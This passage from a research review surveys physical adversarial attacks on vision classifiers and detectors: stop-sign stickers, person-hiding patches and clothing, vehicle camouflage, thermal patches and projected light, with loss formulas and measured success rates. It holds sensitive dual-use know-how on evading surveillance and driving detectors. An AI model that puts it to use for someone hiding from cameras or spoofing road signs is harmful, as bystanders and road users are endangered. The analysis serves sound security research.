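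Lu's and Eykholt's groups attacked different detectors, which may explain why Eykholt's stickers worked even though Lu found that small patterns fail. Lu's localised patterns failed on Faster R-CNN, where Eykholt's stickers also had their lowest success rate, 18.9% outdoors. A pair of stickers may be too little to fool Faster R-CNN reliably, but the evidence isn't conclusive, because Eykholt's group computed the stickers for YOLO v2 and did not try the same method directly on Faster R-CNN.

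### Making a detector report a sign that isn't there

Eykholt and colleagues also reversed the goal with what they call a creation attack, in which a sticker on a wall or cupboard makes the detector report a stop sign where there is none.

The loss for this attack has two phases. At first the program raises only the confidence that a box contains an object. Once the confidence passes 0.2, the program raises the probability that the object is a stop sign. The detector keeps a box if the product of these two values, its score, is above a threshold, which was 0.1 in these experiments. A box on a bare wall might have a confidence of 0.02 and a stop-sign probability of 0.10, which gives a score of 0.002. When the confidence is above 0.2 and the probability above 0.5, the score is above 0.1 and the detector keeps the box. During the optimisation, the program pastes the sticker at random places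 in the scene, much as Brown's group had done with the adversarial patch for classifiers.

Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The rate varied with the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement. The researchers called the result preliminary and thought it varied because they had simulated fewer conditions than in the disappearance attack.

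In one respect, fooling a detector with the sticker is easier than fooling a classifier. The detector only has to report an object where the sticker is, whereas Brown's toaster patch had to outscore the real objects in the scene. An attacker could use such stickers to flood a road-sign detector with false signs, which Eykholt and colleagues compare to a denial-of-service attack on a computer network.

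## Why research turned to detectors and what it produced, 2019 to 2026

Up to 2018, researchers published about three times as many physical attacks on classifiers as on detectors. From 2019 they published roughly equal numbers of each, and most of the new attacks on detectors were designed to hide people or vehicles rather than stop signs.

### How the attacks divide by task

Two surveys list individual physical attacks with their years of publication. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists 38 attacks on recognition models and about 30 on detectors, including four on related tasks such as object tracking. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks up to 2023. It files seven attacks on road-sign classifiers, including the original RP2, under "Traffic Sign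 Detection". If those seven are counted as attacks on classifiers, the list has 31 attacks on classifiers and 32 on detectors.

| Year | Wang: recognition | Wang: detection | Chattopadhyay: classification | Chattopadhyay: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2018 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2020 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 2021 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 2022 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
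| 2023 | – | – | 1 | 6 |

Work on classifiers did not decline after 2018, at least until 2022. Work on detectors started from a smaller base and caught up by growing faster. Both lists are incomplete, so differences of one or two papers in a year mean little.

Whether classification or detection has drawn more attacks overall depends on how face recognition is counted. Wang and colleagues include 11 attacks on face recognition in their recognition category, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues leave face recognition out. Without those 11, detection also leads in Wang's list, by about 30 to 27. The true number of attacks on face recognition is much larger than 11. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) covers 40 papers. Some later face recognition systems fit the definition of a classifier less well than Sharif's network does, because they compare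 two faces and report how similar they are.

### Reasons for attacking detectors

The usual reason for studying detectors is that surveillance and driving software has to find an object before it can do anything else. The cameras record a whole corridor or street, and nobody crops the image to the object beforehand. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a person the detector misses is also missing from everything that depends on it, such as video search and automatic alerts.

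Researchers' choice of applications reflects this. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey since updated, sorts 68 attack papers by application: 37 concern driving, 16 surveillance, 11 face recognition, 3 remote sensing and 1 robots. Most attacks on detectors target vehicles or people, and only a few target traffic signs, according to *PADetBench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing such attacks.

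Another reason was that attacks on detectors had been studied less. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes attacks on classifiers as extensively studied and argues that detection poses its own problems.

### A patch that hides a person

In 2019 Thys and colleagues made the best-known patch of this kind, a printed square of cardboard that a person holds in front of their body to hide from a detector. People are harder to hide than stop signs because they vary more in appearance, with different clothes, builds and poses. The attacker therefore averages the loss over many photographs of different people, much as Brown's group had averaged over unrelated scenes for the toaster patch.

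Wang and colleagues list three techniques that kept Thys's patch working when printed: EOT, total variation and the non-printability score. All three came from attacks on classifiers. The patch was not quite the first of its type, since both surveys list a wearable "invisible cloak" against person detectors from 2018.

Yan and colleagues later compared Thys's patch with newer ones, using mean average precision (mAP). Average precision combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that the detector finds, across all confidence thresholds. Yan and colleagues treated the detector's output on unpatched pictures as correct, so a patch with no effect would leave the mAP at 100%, and a lower mAP means a stronger attack.

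| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys's patch (2019) | 5.66% | 13.39% | 39.41% |
| UPC, a camouflage pattern (2020) | 48.62% | 53.67% | 61.87% |
| NAP, from an image generator (2021) | 12.06% | 19.83% | 42.47% |
| TriPatch, Yan's own (2026) | 0.89% | 6.19% | 28.40% |

Thys's patch was still stronger than two of its successors. However, a program pasted all the patches into stored photographs for this test, so the table doesn't show how well they work when printed. Yan and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing well. The comparison suits flat patches, which may have put UPC at a disadvantage.

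### Clothing that bends

Unlike a cardboard square, a printed T-shirt stretches and wrinkles as its wearer moves. EOT normally rotates and rescales a flat picture, which cannot imitate this because neighbouring parts of the cloth move in different directions.

The adversarial T-shirt of 2020 handled the problem with thin-plate splines, a standard way of bending a flat picture smoothly. Suppose someone marks a set of points on a shirt and records where each one lies in a photograph of the wrinkled cloth. The spline moves every other point q of the pattern to

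f(q) = a + Bq + Σ wᵢ · U(|q − pᵢ|), with U(r) = r² log r

Here pᵢ are the marked points. The terms a and B shift, rotate, stretch or slant the whole picture. Each weight wᵢ adds a local bend around one marked point. A small system of equations gives the weights that move every marked point to its recorded position with the least total bending. If one marked point moves three pixels to the left and its neighbour stays still, the cloth between them usually moves left by between zero and three pixels.

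The attacker bends the pattern differently in each of EOT's simulated views. Because f is smooth, the gradient can still pass back through it to the pattern.

Thin-plate splines are one of the clearer examples of a technique that physical attacks on detectors introduced. In Wang's tables, they appear only in attacks on detectors: the T-shirt, another "invisible cloak" from 2020 and a clothing texture from 2022. At about the same time, Komkov and Petiushko used a simpler method to attack face recognition. For a sticker on a hat, they bent and rotated a rectangle to match the curve of the forehead.

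Designing a pattern to allow for bending doesn't help when the wearer turns around and takes it out of view. AdvTexture (2022) repeats its structure over the whole garment, so that some of it faces the camera from any side. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as effective from multiple views.

### Camouflage for a whole vehicle

A flat patch on a car has the same weakness, and car bodies are also curved. Wang and colleagues note that a patch works only from some views, and that most patch attacks paste a flat picture onto a flat photograph, which doesn't match what a camera records when the real surface is curved.

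Vehicle camouflage replaces the patch with a texture that covers the vehicle's entire body. Wang describes two ways to compute this texture. The attacker can optimise a flat image and wrap it over the vehicle, or optimise the colours of a 3D model directly. The second method needs a differentiable renderer, which passes the gradient from the rendered picture back to the 3D model's surface, as in the attack that produced Athalye's turtle.

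Attacking a detector required a different loss and a different scene. The turtle could be shown to a classifier against a plain coloured background, but a car detector has to work on street scenes. FCA, a 2022 camouflage that covers the whole vehicle, therefore includes a function that places the rendered car in a realistic scene. CAC, also from 2022, uses a shortcut much like ShapeShifter's, freezing the highest-scoring region proposals and attacking the label of each one. Tiliwalidi and colleagues report that both performed better than earlier methods.

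Research on vehicle camouflage has continued, for example in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025). Results in this area are hard to rank because painting a real car is expensive and research groups seldom test under the same conditions. *PADetBench* describes a similar problem for physical attacks on detectors in general. It reviews more than forty methods and concludes that most of the experiments did not allow a fair comparison.

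### Patches from an image generator

Optimised patches tend to look like bright noise, which a guard or a passer-by might notice even if the detector doesn't. One remedy is to make the patch with an image generator G, a network trained to turn a short list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. The attacker searches for a z whose picture G(z) fools the model, instead of adjusting the pixels directly, so the patch has a good chance of looking like an ordinary picture.

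This idea reached detectors from face recognition. Sharif's group published a second version of their glasses in 2019, using a generator that they trained on pictures of real frames. For impersonation, Wang and colleagues give the generator's loss as

Σ log(1 − D(G(z))) − κ · (F_t(x + G(z)) − Σ F_i(x + G(z)))

D is a second network that estimates the probability that a picture shows real frames, so the first term is low when the frames look real. F_t is the probability that the face recogniser assigns to the target person, and the last sum covers everyone else. The constant κ sets how much fooling the recogniser counts relative to looking realistic.

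In 2021, NAP applied a similar idea to person detectors, using a generator already trained on real photographs. In Yan's comparison, it was weaker than Thys's patch on all eight detectors. On YOLOv3, for example, mAP was 34.93% under NAP and 13.89% under Thys's patch. Some loss of strength is to be expected, because the search is limited to images the generator can produce.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat objects give off, so it works in the dark, and a person usually stands out against a cooler background. A printed pattern has little effect because differences in colour do not show up as differences in temperature. The infrared goggles of 2012 shone near-infrared light into an ordinary camera, so they don't count as an attack on thermal imaging.

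The first physical attack on a thermal-imaging model appears to have targeted a detector. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues gave pedestrians a board of small light bulbs, whose heat made bright spots in the thermal image. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, and Tiliwalidi and colleagues both credit this attack as the first. Wei and colleagues mention two earlier studies of thermal images, but both changed pixels in stored images, and the one whose subject they describe more fully was about ship detection.

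The surveys by Wang's and Chattopadhyay's groups list thermal attacks only under detection. Thermal attacks therefore seem to have started with detectors, the reverse of the usual order, although both groups could have missed an attack on a thermal classifier.

In 2022 Zhu's group replaced the bulbs with clothing that carried blocks of insulating material in a pattern like a QR code. It hid people from several angles, but making it meant printing the pattern on cloth, hiring a tailor and sticking on each block by hand. Wei and colleagues simplified this to a few pieces of aerogel, an insulating material that looks uniformly dark to a thermal camera. An attacker cannot choose its colour, so only the shape and position are left to optimise:

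x′ = x · (1 − M) + h · M

Here x is the thermal picture, h is the grey value of the aerogel, and M is a mask that is 1 where the material covers the person and 0 elsewhere. Like the detector version of RP2, the attack aims to lower the highest confidence among all the boxes.

Without a constraint, the search would scatter the mask over hundreds of separate pixels, which nobody could cut out. Wei and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards clustering. For each pixel, the program counts the pairs of covered pixels that touch each other among its eight neighbours, then divides by 28, the number of possible pairs. If all eight are covered, 12 pairs touch and the value is 12 ÷ 28, or 0.43. It falls to 2 ÷ 28, or 0.07, if only the three above are covered, and to zero if only the four corners are. Mask entries can take values between 0 and 1 during the search, so the program uses a smooth version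 of this count that can be optimised by gradient. Further terms keep the patch small and push each entry towards 0 or 1.

Wei and colleagues report success rates above 90% against a pedestrian detector and a vehicle detector, across different angles, distances, poses and scenes. Making the patch takes about half an hour, 5% of the time needed to make the clothing.

That method needs the detector's gradient. Tiliwalidi and colleagues showed that an attack can work without it, using simple shapes and repeated queries. They hide cold patches inside a person's clothes, arranged as two lines, a triangle or an ellipse, for less than five dollars. Two lines take eight numbers to describe, a triangle six and an ellipse four. They search for good values with particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of candidates and moves each one partly towards its own best result and partly towards the group's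 best.

| Shape | Digital success | Average queries | Physical success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 93.1% | 71.7 | 61.1% |
| Triangle | 86.8% | 113.1 | 61.2% |
| Ellipse | 100.0% | 2.57 | 96.2% |

The physical rates are averages over several distances. The ellipse attack took only 2.57 queries on average, which suggests that almost any ellipse of the permitted size works. The search may therefore contribute little, and much of the effect may come from covering a large part of the person's heat. The lines and triangles are better evidence of an optimised attack, but their rates fell by 26 to 32 percentage points between the digital and the physical test.

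Work on this target continues with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (August 2026), which uses 3D modelling.

### Aerial images, and the first attack on each task

Fewer papers cover physical attacks on aerial images. The only one in Wang's tables dates from 2022 and targets a detector. It used EOT, total variation and the non-printability score, which came from attacks on classifiers. Neither list contains a physical attack on an aerial classifier, but with so few papers, this is weak evidence that attacks on detectors came first. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a more recent example, a camouflage from 2025 that covers a whole object to hide it from remote-sensing detectors.

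The viewing angle varies less for an overhead camera than for one on a road, but the target may be only a few dozen pixels wide. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* found that small objects were easier to attack. That advantage may disappear when the pattern is printed, because a camera far overhead records little of its detail.

The table gives the earliest known physical attack with a computed pattern on each task.

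| Task | Earliest attack | How clear the record is |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday image classification | Kurakin's printed images, 2016 | Clear |
| Face recognition | Sharif's glasses, 2016 | Clear |
| Road-sign classification | RP2, 2017 | Fairly clear |
| Road-sign detection | Lu's and Eykholt's stop signs, December 2017 | Clear, apart from Lu's weak attempt in July |
| Person detection | "Invisible cloak", 2018 | Fairly clear, though Thys's patch is better known |
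| Vehicle detection | CAMOU camouflage, 2019 | Earliest in both surveys |
| Thermal person detection | Zhu's bulb board, 2021 | Fairly clear |
| Aerial object detection | Printed patch, 2022 | Unclear |

### Transferable patches in 2026

Most of the attacks in both of Wang's tables are white-box. But by 2026, researchers working on new patches mainly wanted them to transfer to detectors that the attacker cannot inspect. Two papers from April 2026 show how far this work has progressed, though little of the evidence comes from physical tests.

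Yan and colleagues designed TriPatch to attack three parts of a pedestrian detector together. The first term in its loss lowers the average confidence of the "person" boxes. The second penalises confident boxes that overlap the person's true position, in order to push them off target. The third concerns non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping boxes. For each pair among the most confident boxes, it adds

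log(1 + e^(overlap − 0.5)) × c₁ × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the two confidences and 0.5 is a typical threshold for deletion. Yan and colleagues say that this term makes the boxes delete each other, but lowering it has the opposite tendency. Two boxes with confidences of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8 contribute 0.69. Moving them apart until the overlap is 0.2 reduces this to 0.45, and at that overlap the detector keeps both. Halving the confidences instead reduces it to 0.17. The term probably helps because it is another way to lower confidence. Yan and colleagues did find that removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack.

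They tested every combination of eight detectors, computing the patch on one and trying it on another. Their text and table labels conflict over which detector is the target, but the text's reading is more plausible. On that reading, YOLOv2's mAP on the INRIA pedestrian photographs is 1.15% or less whichever detector produced the patch, while Faster R-CNN's is between 28% and 44%. The target matters more than the source, and age doesn't explain the difference, since Faster R-CNN is older than every YOLO version in the test.

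For the physical test, Yan and colleagues photographed volunteers wearing a printed patch 24 centimetres square. The volunteers stood 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres away, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each of the nine combinations. The success rates appear only in a chart. Yan and colleagues write that the patch worked better at 1 to 1.5 metres than at 0.5, and better from the front than from the sides, where they call its effect "acceptable". They treat 1.5 metres as long range for surveillance, which is hard to accept, since the stop-sign tests of 2017 ranged from about that distance to 12 metres. At 10 metres, the patch would appear less than a sixth as wide as at 1.5.

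*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (also from April) presents AdvAD, which computes one patch against two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and adjusts the weight of each during the search. The 2024 survey of attacks on detectors had already found that using varied source models helps transfer considerably. The table gives the mAP on a standard collection of everyday photographs. "AdvPatch" is apparently Thys's method, recomputed for YOLOv5 alone.

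| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.75% | 45.61% | 52.07% |
| AdvPatch | 25.24% | 33.57% | 37.47% |
| AdvAD | 23.61% | 29.27% | 32.08% |
| AdvAD, computed on YOLOv5 and SSD instead | 33.09% | 33.87% | 21.00% |

Covering part of an object also makes it harder to detect, so the white patch serves as a control. Both computed patterns reduce detection far more than the white patch does. Transfer is fairly compared on detectors that neither patch used as a source. On SSD, AdvAD is about 5 points stronger than AdvPatch. On Faster R-CNN, the version computed on YOLOv5 and SSD does no better than AdvPatch. A second source model therefore improved transfer to SSD but not to Faster R-CNN.

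The adaptive weights, a main novelty of AdvAD, make surprisingly little difference. Removing them alone raises the mAP by less than half a point on each detector, while removing only total variation, the smoothness penalty that Sharif's group applied to glasses in 2016, raises it by 8.5 points on Faster R-CNN.

AdvAD's physical tests consist of example pictures, taken indoors and outdoors, of printed patches on vehicles and people. The paper calls the success rates high but gives no figures, distances or angles, so its evidence for transfer comes from digital tests.

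## Bringing detector methods back to image classifiers, 2018 to 2026

Few papers apply physical attacks designed for object detectors to image classifiers. The clearest case is a 2021 comparison of vehicle camouflage, which included two patterns meant to hide cars from detectors and also tested them on classifiers. Transfers from classifiers to detectors are easier to document. Projected light was first used against classifiers in 2018 and camera-lens stickers in 2019, and each was used against detectors two years later.

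### Converting the loss and the input

An attacker who wants to reuse a detector attack on a classifier has to change the loss first. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, attack both kinds of model with projected light and use almost the same procedure for each. For a detector, their loss is

J = Σ p_b(stop sign), summed over all boxes b

and for a classifier it is

J = p(stop sign)

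A classifier gives "stop sign" a single probability, so there are no multiple scores to sum. Terms for the position or overlap of boxes are also unnecessary. The smoothness penalty and the averaging over viewing conditions do not change.

Classifiers and detectors also receive different inputs. Lovisotto and colleagues gave the detectors whole video frames, resized to 416 by 416 pixels. For the classifiers, they drew a box around the sign by hand, used a program to track it through the video, and resized each crop to 32 by 32 pixels. In their simulated images, the sign is 25 to 90 pixels wide and covers about 0.4% to 5% of a detector's input, but it fills nearly all of the crop. Cropping removes surroundings that might have helped the classifier. The attacker's pattern also loses detail, because it is a projected grid of 25 by 25 coloured cells, and each cell is little more than one pixel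 wide in the crop.

### Why hiding the object is not enough

A detector can report nothing, whereas a classifier must choose a label. Suppose an attack lowers the raw score for "stop" to −1.5, while "speed limit" scores −2 and "yield" scores −3. Many detectors convert each raw score s separately with the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), and discard anything below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, such a detector reports nothing, because even "stop" gets only 0.18. A classifier applies softmax to all three scores together, which gives "stop" about 0.55, so it still chooses "stop".

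| Label | Raw score | Detector (sigmoid) | Classifier (softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (correct) | −1.5 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Speed limit | −2 | 0.12 | 33% |
| Yield | −3 | 0.05 | 12% |

The detector reports no sign, so the attack has succeeded. The classifier still answers "stop".

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change a classifier's probabilities. It can still change a detector's output. If the scores are 3.5 for "stop" and 3 and 2 for two other classes, lowering each by 5 reduces the detector's sigmoid score for "stop" from 0.97 to 0.18. *ACTIVE* (2023), a vehicle camouflage, uses a loss that lowers the detection scores of all valid classes, so that the detector misses the vehicle instead of mislabelling it. Against a classifier, such a loss would help only if it lowered the correct label's score more than another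 label's.

To fool the classifier, the attacker has to make another label score higher than "stop". Lowering the "stop" score slightly further, to −2.1, is enough, because "speed limit" then leads by 44% to 40%. Conversely, an attack that fools the classifier can fail against a detector. With scores of 2 for "stop" and 3 for "speed limit", the classifier outputs "speed limit" with 73% probability, but the sigmoid scores are 0.88 and 0.95, and a detector that reports every label above its threshold still reports a stop sign.

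Hiding works on a classifier that has a label for "nothing here", such as those in the Viola-Jones detector, which label each window "face" or "not face". Hiding can also work if the system ignores low-confidence predictions. Lovisotto and colleagues set a threshold of 0.5 for their two classifiers, so their success rates may include frames in which "stop" was still the most probable label but had a probability below 0.5.

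### Vehicle camouflage on classifiers

CAMOU (2019) and UPC (2020) are camouflage patterns for cars, designed to attack detectors. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* reports that the CAMOU attacker trains a network to imitate the simulator and the detector together, then searches for the pattern with the lowest predicted detection score. UPC attacks both stages of a two-stage detector, the region proposals and the labels.

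In March 2021 Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, tested both patterns on four classifiers and four detectors, as rivals to a camouflage of their own. Their method needs hardly any conversion between the two tasks, because its main loss uses neither a box nor a final probability. It uses an attention map, which shows how much each part of the picture contributes to the score for "car". The program marks the connected regions where attention is high and minimises

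L = (1/K) · Σ Gₖ ÷ (N − Nₖ)

K is the number of regions, Gₖ the total attention in region k, Nₖ its number of pixels, and N the number of pixels in the whole map. On a map of 100 pixels, one region of 20 pixels with a total attention of 16 gives a loss of 16 ÷ 80, or 0.20. If the attack breaks it into two regions, each with 5 pixels and a total attention of 2, the loss falls to about 0.02. A second term keeps the paint close to a picture people might expect on a car, such as a smiling face, especially along the picture's edges.

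To switch tasks, the researchers changed the weight of the second term and the network that supplies the attention map (ResNet-50 for classification, YOLOv4 for detection). They tested the result only on other models, so every test was black-box.

For the physical test, they printed each camouflage, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs from eight directions, at three heights and two distances, in three settings. The table gives averages over the four models of each kind. The detection score is a precision measure that counts a predicted box as correct only if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

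| Camouflage | Classifiers: accuracy | Detectors: precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 88.0% |
| CAMOU | 36.5% | 71.4% |
| UPC | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| MeshAdv, computed separately for each task | 37.3% | 70.1% |
| Dual Attention Suppression | 30.9% | 62.0% |

CAMOU and UPC reduced the classifiers' correct answers by a little over a fifth and the detectors' precision by about a fifth. By this measure, the two methods harmed classifiers about as much as detectors, although they were designed for detectors. They also did about as much harm to classifiers as MeshAdv, a method that began with classifiers.

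However, this result only weakly supports a general claim. The classifiers already misclassified the plain toy car more than half of the time, and any new paint may also confuse them. In a simulated test, Wang, Liu and colleagues computed a texture without the attention loss, and average accuracy still fell from 65.1% to 58.2%. The full attack reduced it to 39.5%, so unusual paint alone could account for about a quarter of the drop. No one redesigned CAMOU or UPC for classifiers either, so the experiment shows that the patterns have some effect on classifiers but does not document a transfer of method.

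Cases like this are also hard to find because surveys categorize them by the better-known half of their experiments. Both the automated-driving review and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) list Dual Attention Suppression under vehicle detection, although half of its main tests were on classifiers.

### Light from a projector

In 2018, Nichols and Jasper used an ordinary office projector to attack a classifier that had only ten labels. The pattern was one coloured square in a 32-by-32 grid, described by five numbers, two for position and three for colour. They searched with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly varies the best. The projector displayed each candidate, a camera photographed the scene, and the classifier scored the photograph, so the search needed no gradient or simulation.

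The probability of "horse" for a printed picture of a horse fell from 98% to 22%. For a toy car, "automobile" fell from 89% to 43% and "truck" rose from 11% to 57%.

A larger test with ten figurines was less favourable. Nichols and Jasper compared the optimised square with a randomly placed one and with plain white light. Four of the figurines (the car, bird, horse and ship) kept a probability of about 100% under every kind of light. For the aeroplane, white light alone lowered the average from 1.00 to 0.15, and the optimised square lowered it only slightly further, to 0.13. For the frog, white light was the stronger attack. Optimisation succeeded most clearly with the dog, where the average was 0.39, compared with 0.51 under white light. These averages seem to include all 200 candidates from each search, even the weak early ones, so they probably understate how well the best pattern worked.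 Still, most of the effect came from the brighter light and the fragility of the classifier.

The experiment also had two problems that a detector's bounding box would partly solve. First, most of the vulnerable figurines were small, which left more of the picture to the background, although the largest figurine, the truck, was also vulnerable. Second, a square of light falling only on the background could change the label. Because the classifier labels the whole picture, a wrong label doesn't show that the attack changed the classifier's response to the object.

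Two years later, Lovisotto and colleagues extended projected-light attacks to detectors. They placed a projector 2 metres from a real stop sign and shone 27 colours on it in turn. From the recordings, they trained a small network to predict what the camera would see for any combination of surface colour and projected colour. Gradients could then pass from the detector or classifier through this network to the projected image. In their simulated scenes, the sign stands on a post beside a road. They credit this idea to a 2019 attack on detectors by Zhao and colleagues, who had found that the post helps a detector. A method that also attacks classifiers thus borrows a small element from detection, though the classifier's crop removes most of the post.

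They tested YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN (an extension of Faster R-CNN) and the two sign classifiers Eykholt's group built for RP2. The table gives the share of video frames in which each model failed to recognise the stop sign in a slightly dimmed lecture hall (120 lux).

| Pattern computed for | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 73.4% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 98.7% | 97.1% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
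| LISA-CNN | 29.4% | 28.1% | 100.0% | 6.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 40.5% | 37.0% | 51.4% | 99.9% |

Every pattern worked almost perfectly on the model it was made for, so the method transfers easily between the two tasks. Patterns made for detectors, however, had little or no effect on the classifiers, while patterns made for classifiers hid the sign from the detectors in 28% to 41% of frames.

Brighter surroundings washed the patterns out. At 600 lux, the success rate of each pattern on the model it was designed for was 57.5% for LISA-CNN, 17.8% for YOLOv3, 7.2% for GTSRB-CNN and 0.4% for Mask R-CNN. Each task had one vulnerable model and one resistant one, so success depended more on the individual network than on the task. The transfer results also became erratic at this brightness. The YOLOv3 pattern fooled GTSRB-CNN in 32.5% of frames, over four times as often as GTSRB-CNN's own pattern, which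 suggests that something other than the computed design was causing errors.

In a road test shortly before sunset, a car drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres per hour while the projector showed patterns computed indoors. Between 18 and 7 metres away, both classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and both detectors missed it in over 77% of frames.

### Labels that mean almost the same thing

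*CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) continues the work on projected light against classifiers by computing one faint pattern to fool three classifiers together. The researchers considered using YOLO to find the object's bounding box and keeping the light inside it, but thought an extra model would add complexity and might be unreliable. Instead, they used the classifiers' own attention maps to steer the light towards the object. In tests with ten objects and seven camera positions or zoom settings, the untargeted attack succeeded 82.02% of the time. It did equally well without the attention maps, which mainly made the pattern fainter. On four classifiers that the attack had not used, success fell to between 29% and 58%.

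Targeted attacks ran into a problem with the labels. A pattern meant to turn a teddy bear into a "rooster" might instead produce "hen". Everyday-image classifiers with 1,000 labels have many such pairs, and a narrow lead in simulation can disappear when a camera records the scene. Li and colleagues therefore divide the raw scores by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

maximise log softmax(z_target ÷ T)

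Suppose "rooster" scores 10 and "hen" scores 9. With T at 1, "rooster" has 73% of the probability shared by the two. With T at 5, it has only 55%, so the program keeps pushing the scores apart. The gap must reach 5 for "rooster" to get back to 73%.

Similar labels cause a different problem for untargeted attacks, because the researcher must decide what counts as wrong. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, point out that a classifier may label the same object "wall clock" from one side and "analog clock" from another. They treat the label that the classifier gives most often across all the views without an attack as the true label for that classifier. If that label is "wall clock", a photograph labelled "analog clock" counts as a successful attack, even if the classifier would have given it the same label without the attack. Detectors have this problem too, but a disappearance attack avoids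 it because success only requires that no box remains.

To handle a moving camera, Han and colleagues photographed the scene from 18 positions and built a 3D simulation of how projected light falls on it. They then averaged the loss over all 18 views, much as EOT does. They tested the patterns on five scenes, each from 20 new camera positions.

| Method | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
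| CAPAA | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| VIPA | 74.89% | 32.00% |

In a test on three other scenes, a pattern computed from a single view produced a wrong label 50.7% of the time but the chosen label only 10.2% of the time. With nine views, the rates rose to 79.3% and 29.4%. The targeted rates are better evidence because an unstable label is unlikely to change to the chosen one by accident. The new viewing positions varied much more in angle than in distance. For one scene, an envelope, they reached 57 degrees to the side but were all between 0.63 and 0.75 metres away.

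### A sticker on the camera lens

In April 2019 Li, Schmidt and Kolter attacked a classifier without touching the object or its lighting. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, they print small coloured dots on transparent film and fix it over the lens. Each dot is far out of focus, so it appears as a large translucent spot:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · c, with α = α_max · exp(−(d²/r²)^β)

Here x is the original pixel, c the colour of the spot, d the pixel's distance from the spot's centre, and r the spot's radius. The number β controls how sharply the spot fades at its edge. With an α_max of 0.3, a spot of brightness 50 darkens a pixel of brightness 200 to 155 at the centre. If β is 1, a pixel of the same brightness at distance r falls only to about 183. Printing a smaller dot makes the spot fainter but not smaller, so the attacker cannot create fine detail.

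The researchers photographed 50 printed dots to find realistic values for the radius, opacity and fading, then held those values constant and varied only each dot's position and colour. For one dot at a time, the program tried 2,025 positions in each of 10 colours and kept the best, repeating this until the loss stopped improving. It then adjusted the positions using gradients. The sticker had to work on every picture of one kind of object, because the same spots cover whatever the camera sees.

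They filmed objects through stickers with six dots and ran a classifier with 1,000 labels on 1,000 frames for each sticker.

| Object | Target label | Correct | Target | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 271 | 548 | 181 |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 320 | 522 | 158 |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 194 | 605 | 201 |
| Street sign | Envelope | 222 | 525 | 253 |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 330 | 427 | 243 |

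Some of the "other" errors would probably have happened without the stickers, since the classifier recognised only 85% of keyboards and 64% of street signs in stored photographs without spots. But it never labelled those keyboards "mouse" or those street signs "guitar pick", so the stickers must account for nearly all the target labels. The "space bar" result is less impressive because a space bar is part of a keyboard, so the label is hardly a mistake.

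Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, adapted the sticker to detectors in 2021, and their changes show what separates the two tasks. The sticker now had to affect thousands of candidate boxes. It also covered every object in view, and hiding everything would be no better than blocking the lens. They therefore minimised a weighted sum of four terms:

- the stop-sign score (weight 0.74)
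- the overlap between the predicted and true boxes of the stop sign (0.15)
- the change in confidence for all other classes (0.10)
- the non-printability score (0.01)

To bring this attack back to a classifier, an attacker would replace the first term with a classification loss and delete the second and third. The third is unnecessary because the classifier gives only one label, so the attacker has no others to protect.

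Zolfi and colleagues printed a sticker with eight computed spots and filmed a computer screen that was playing recorded drives. YOLOv5 missed 42.27% of the stop signs it had found without a sticker and 21.54% of the other objects. With randomly chosen spots, it missed 20.57% and 19.27%. The computed design therefore doubled the number of missed signs but hardly increased the number of other objects missed. A plain red film hid 93.3% of the signs but also 82.7% of the other objects.

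### Printed objects seen from all sides

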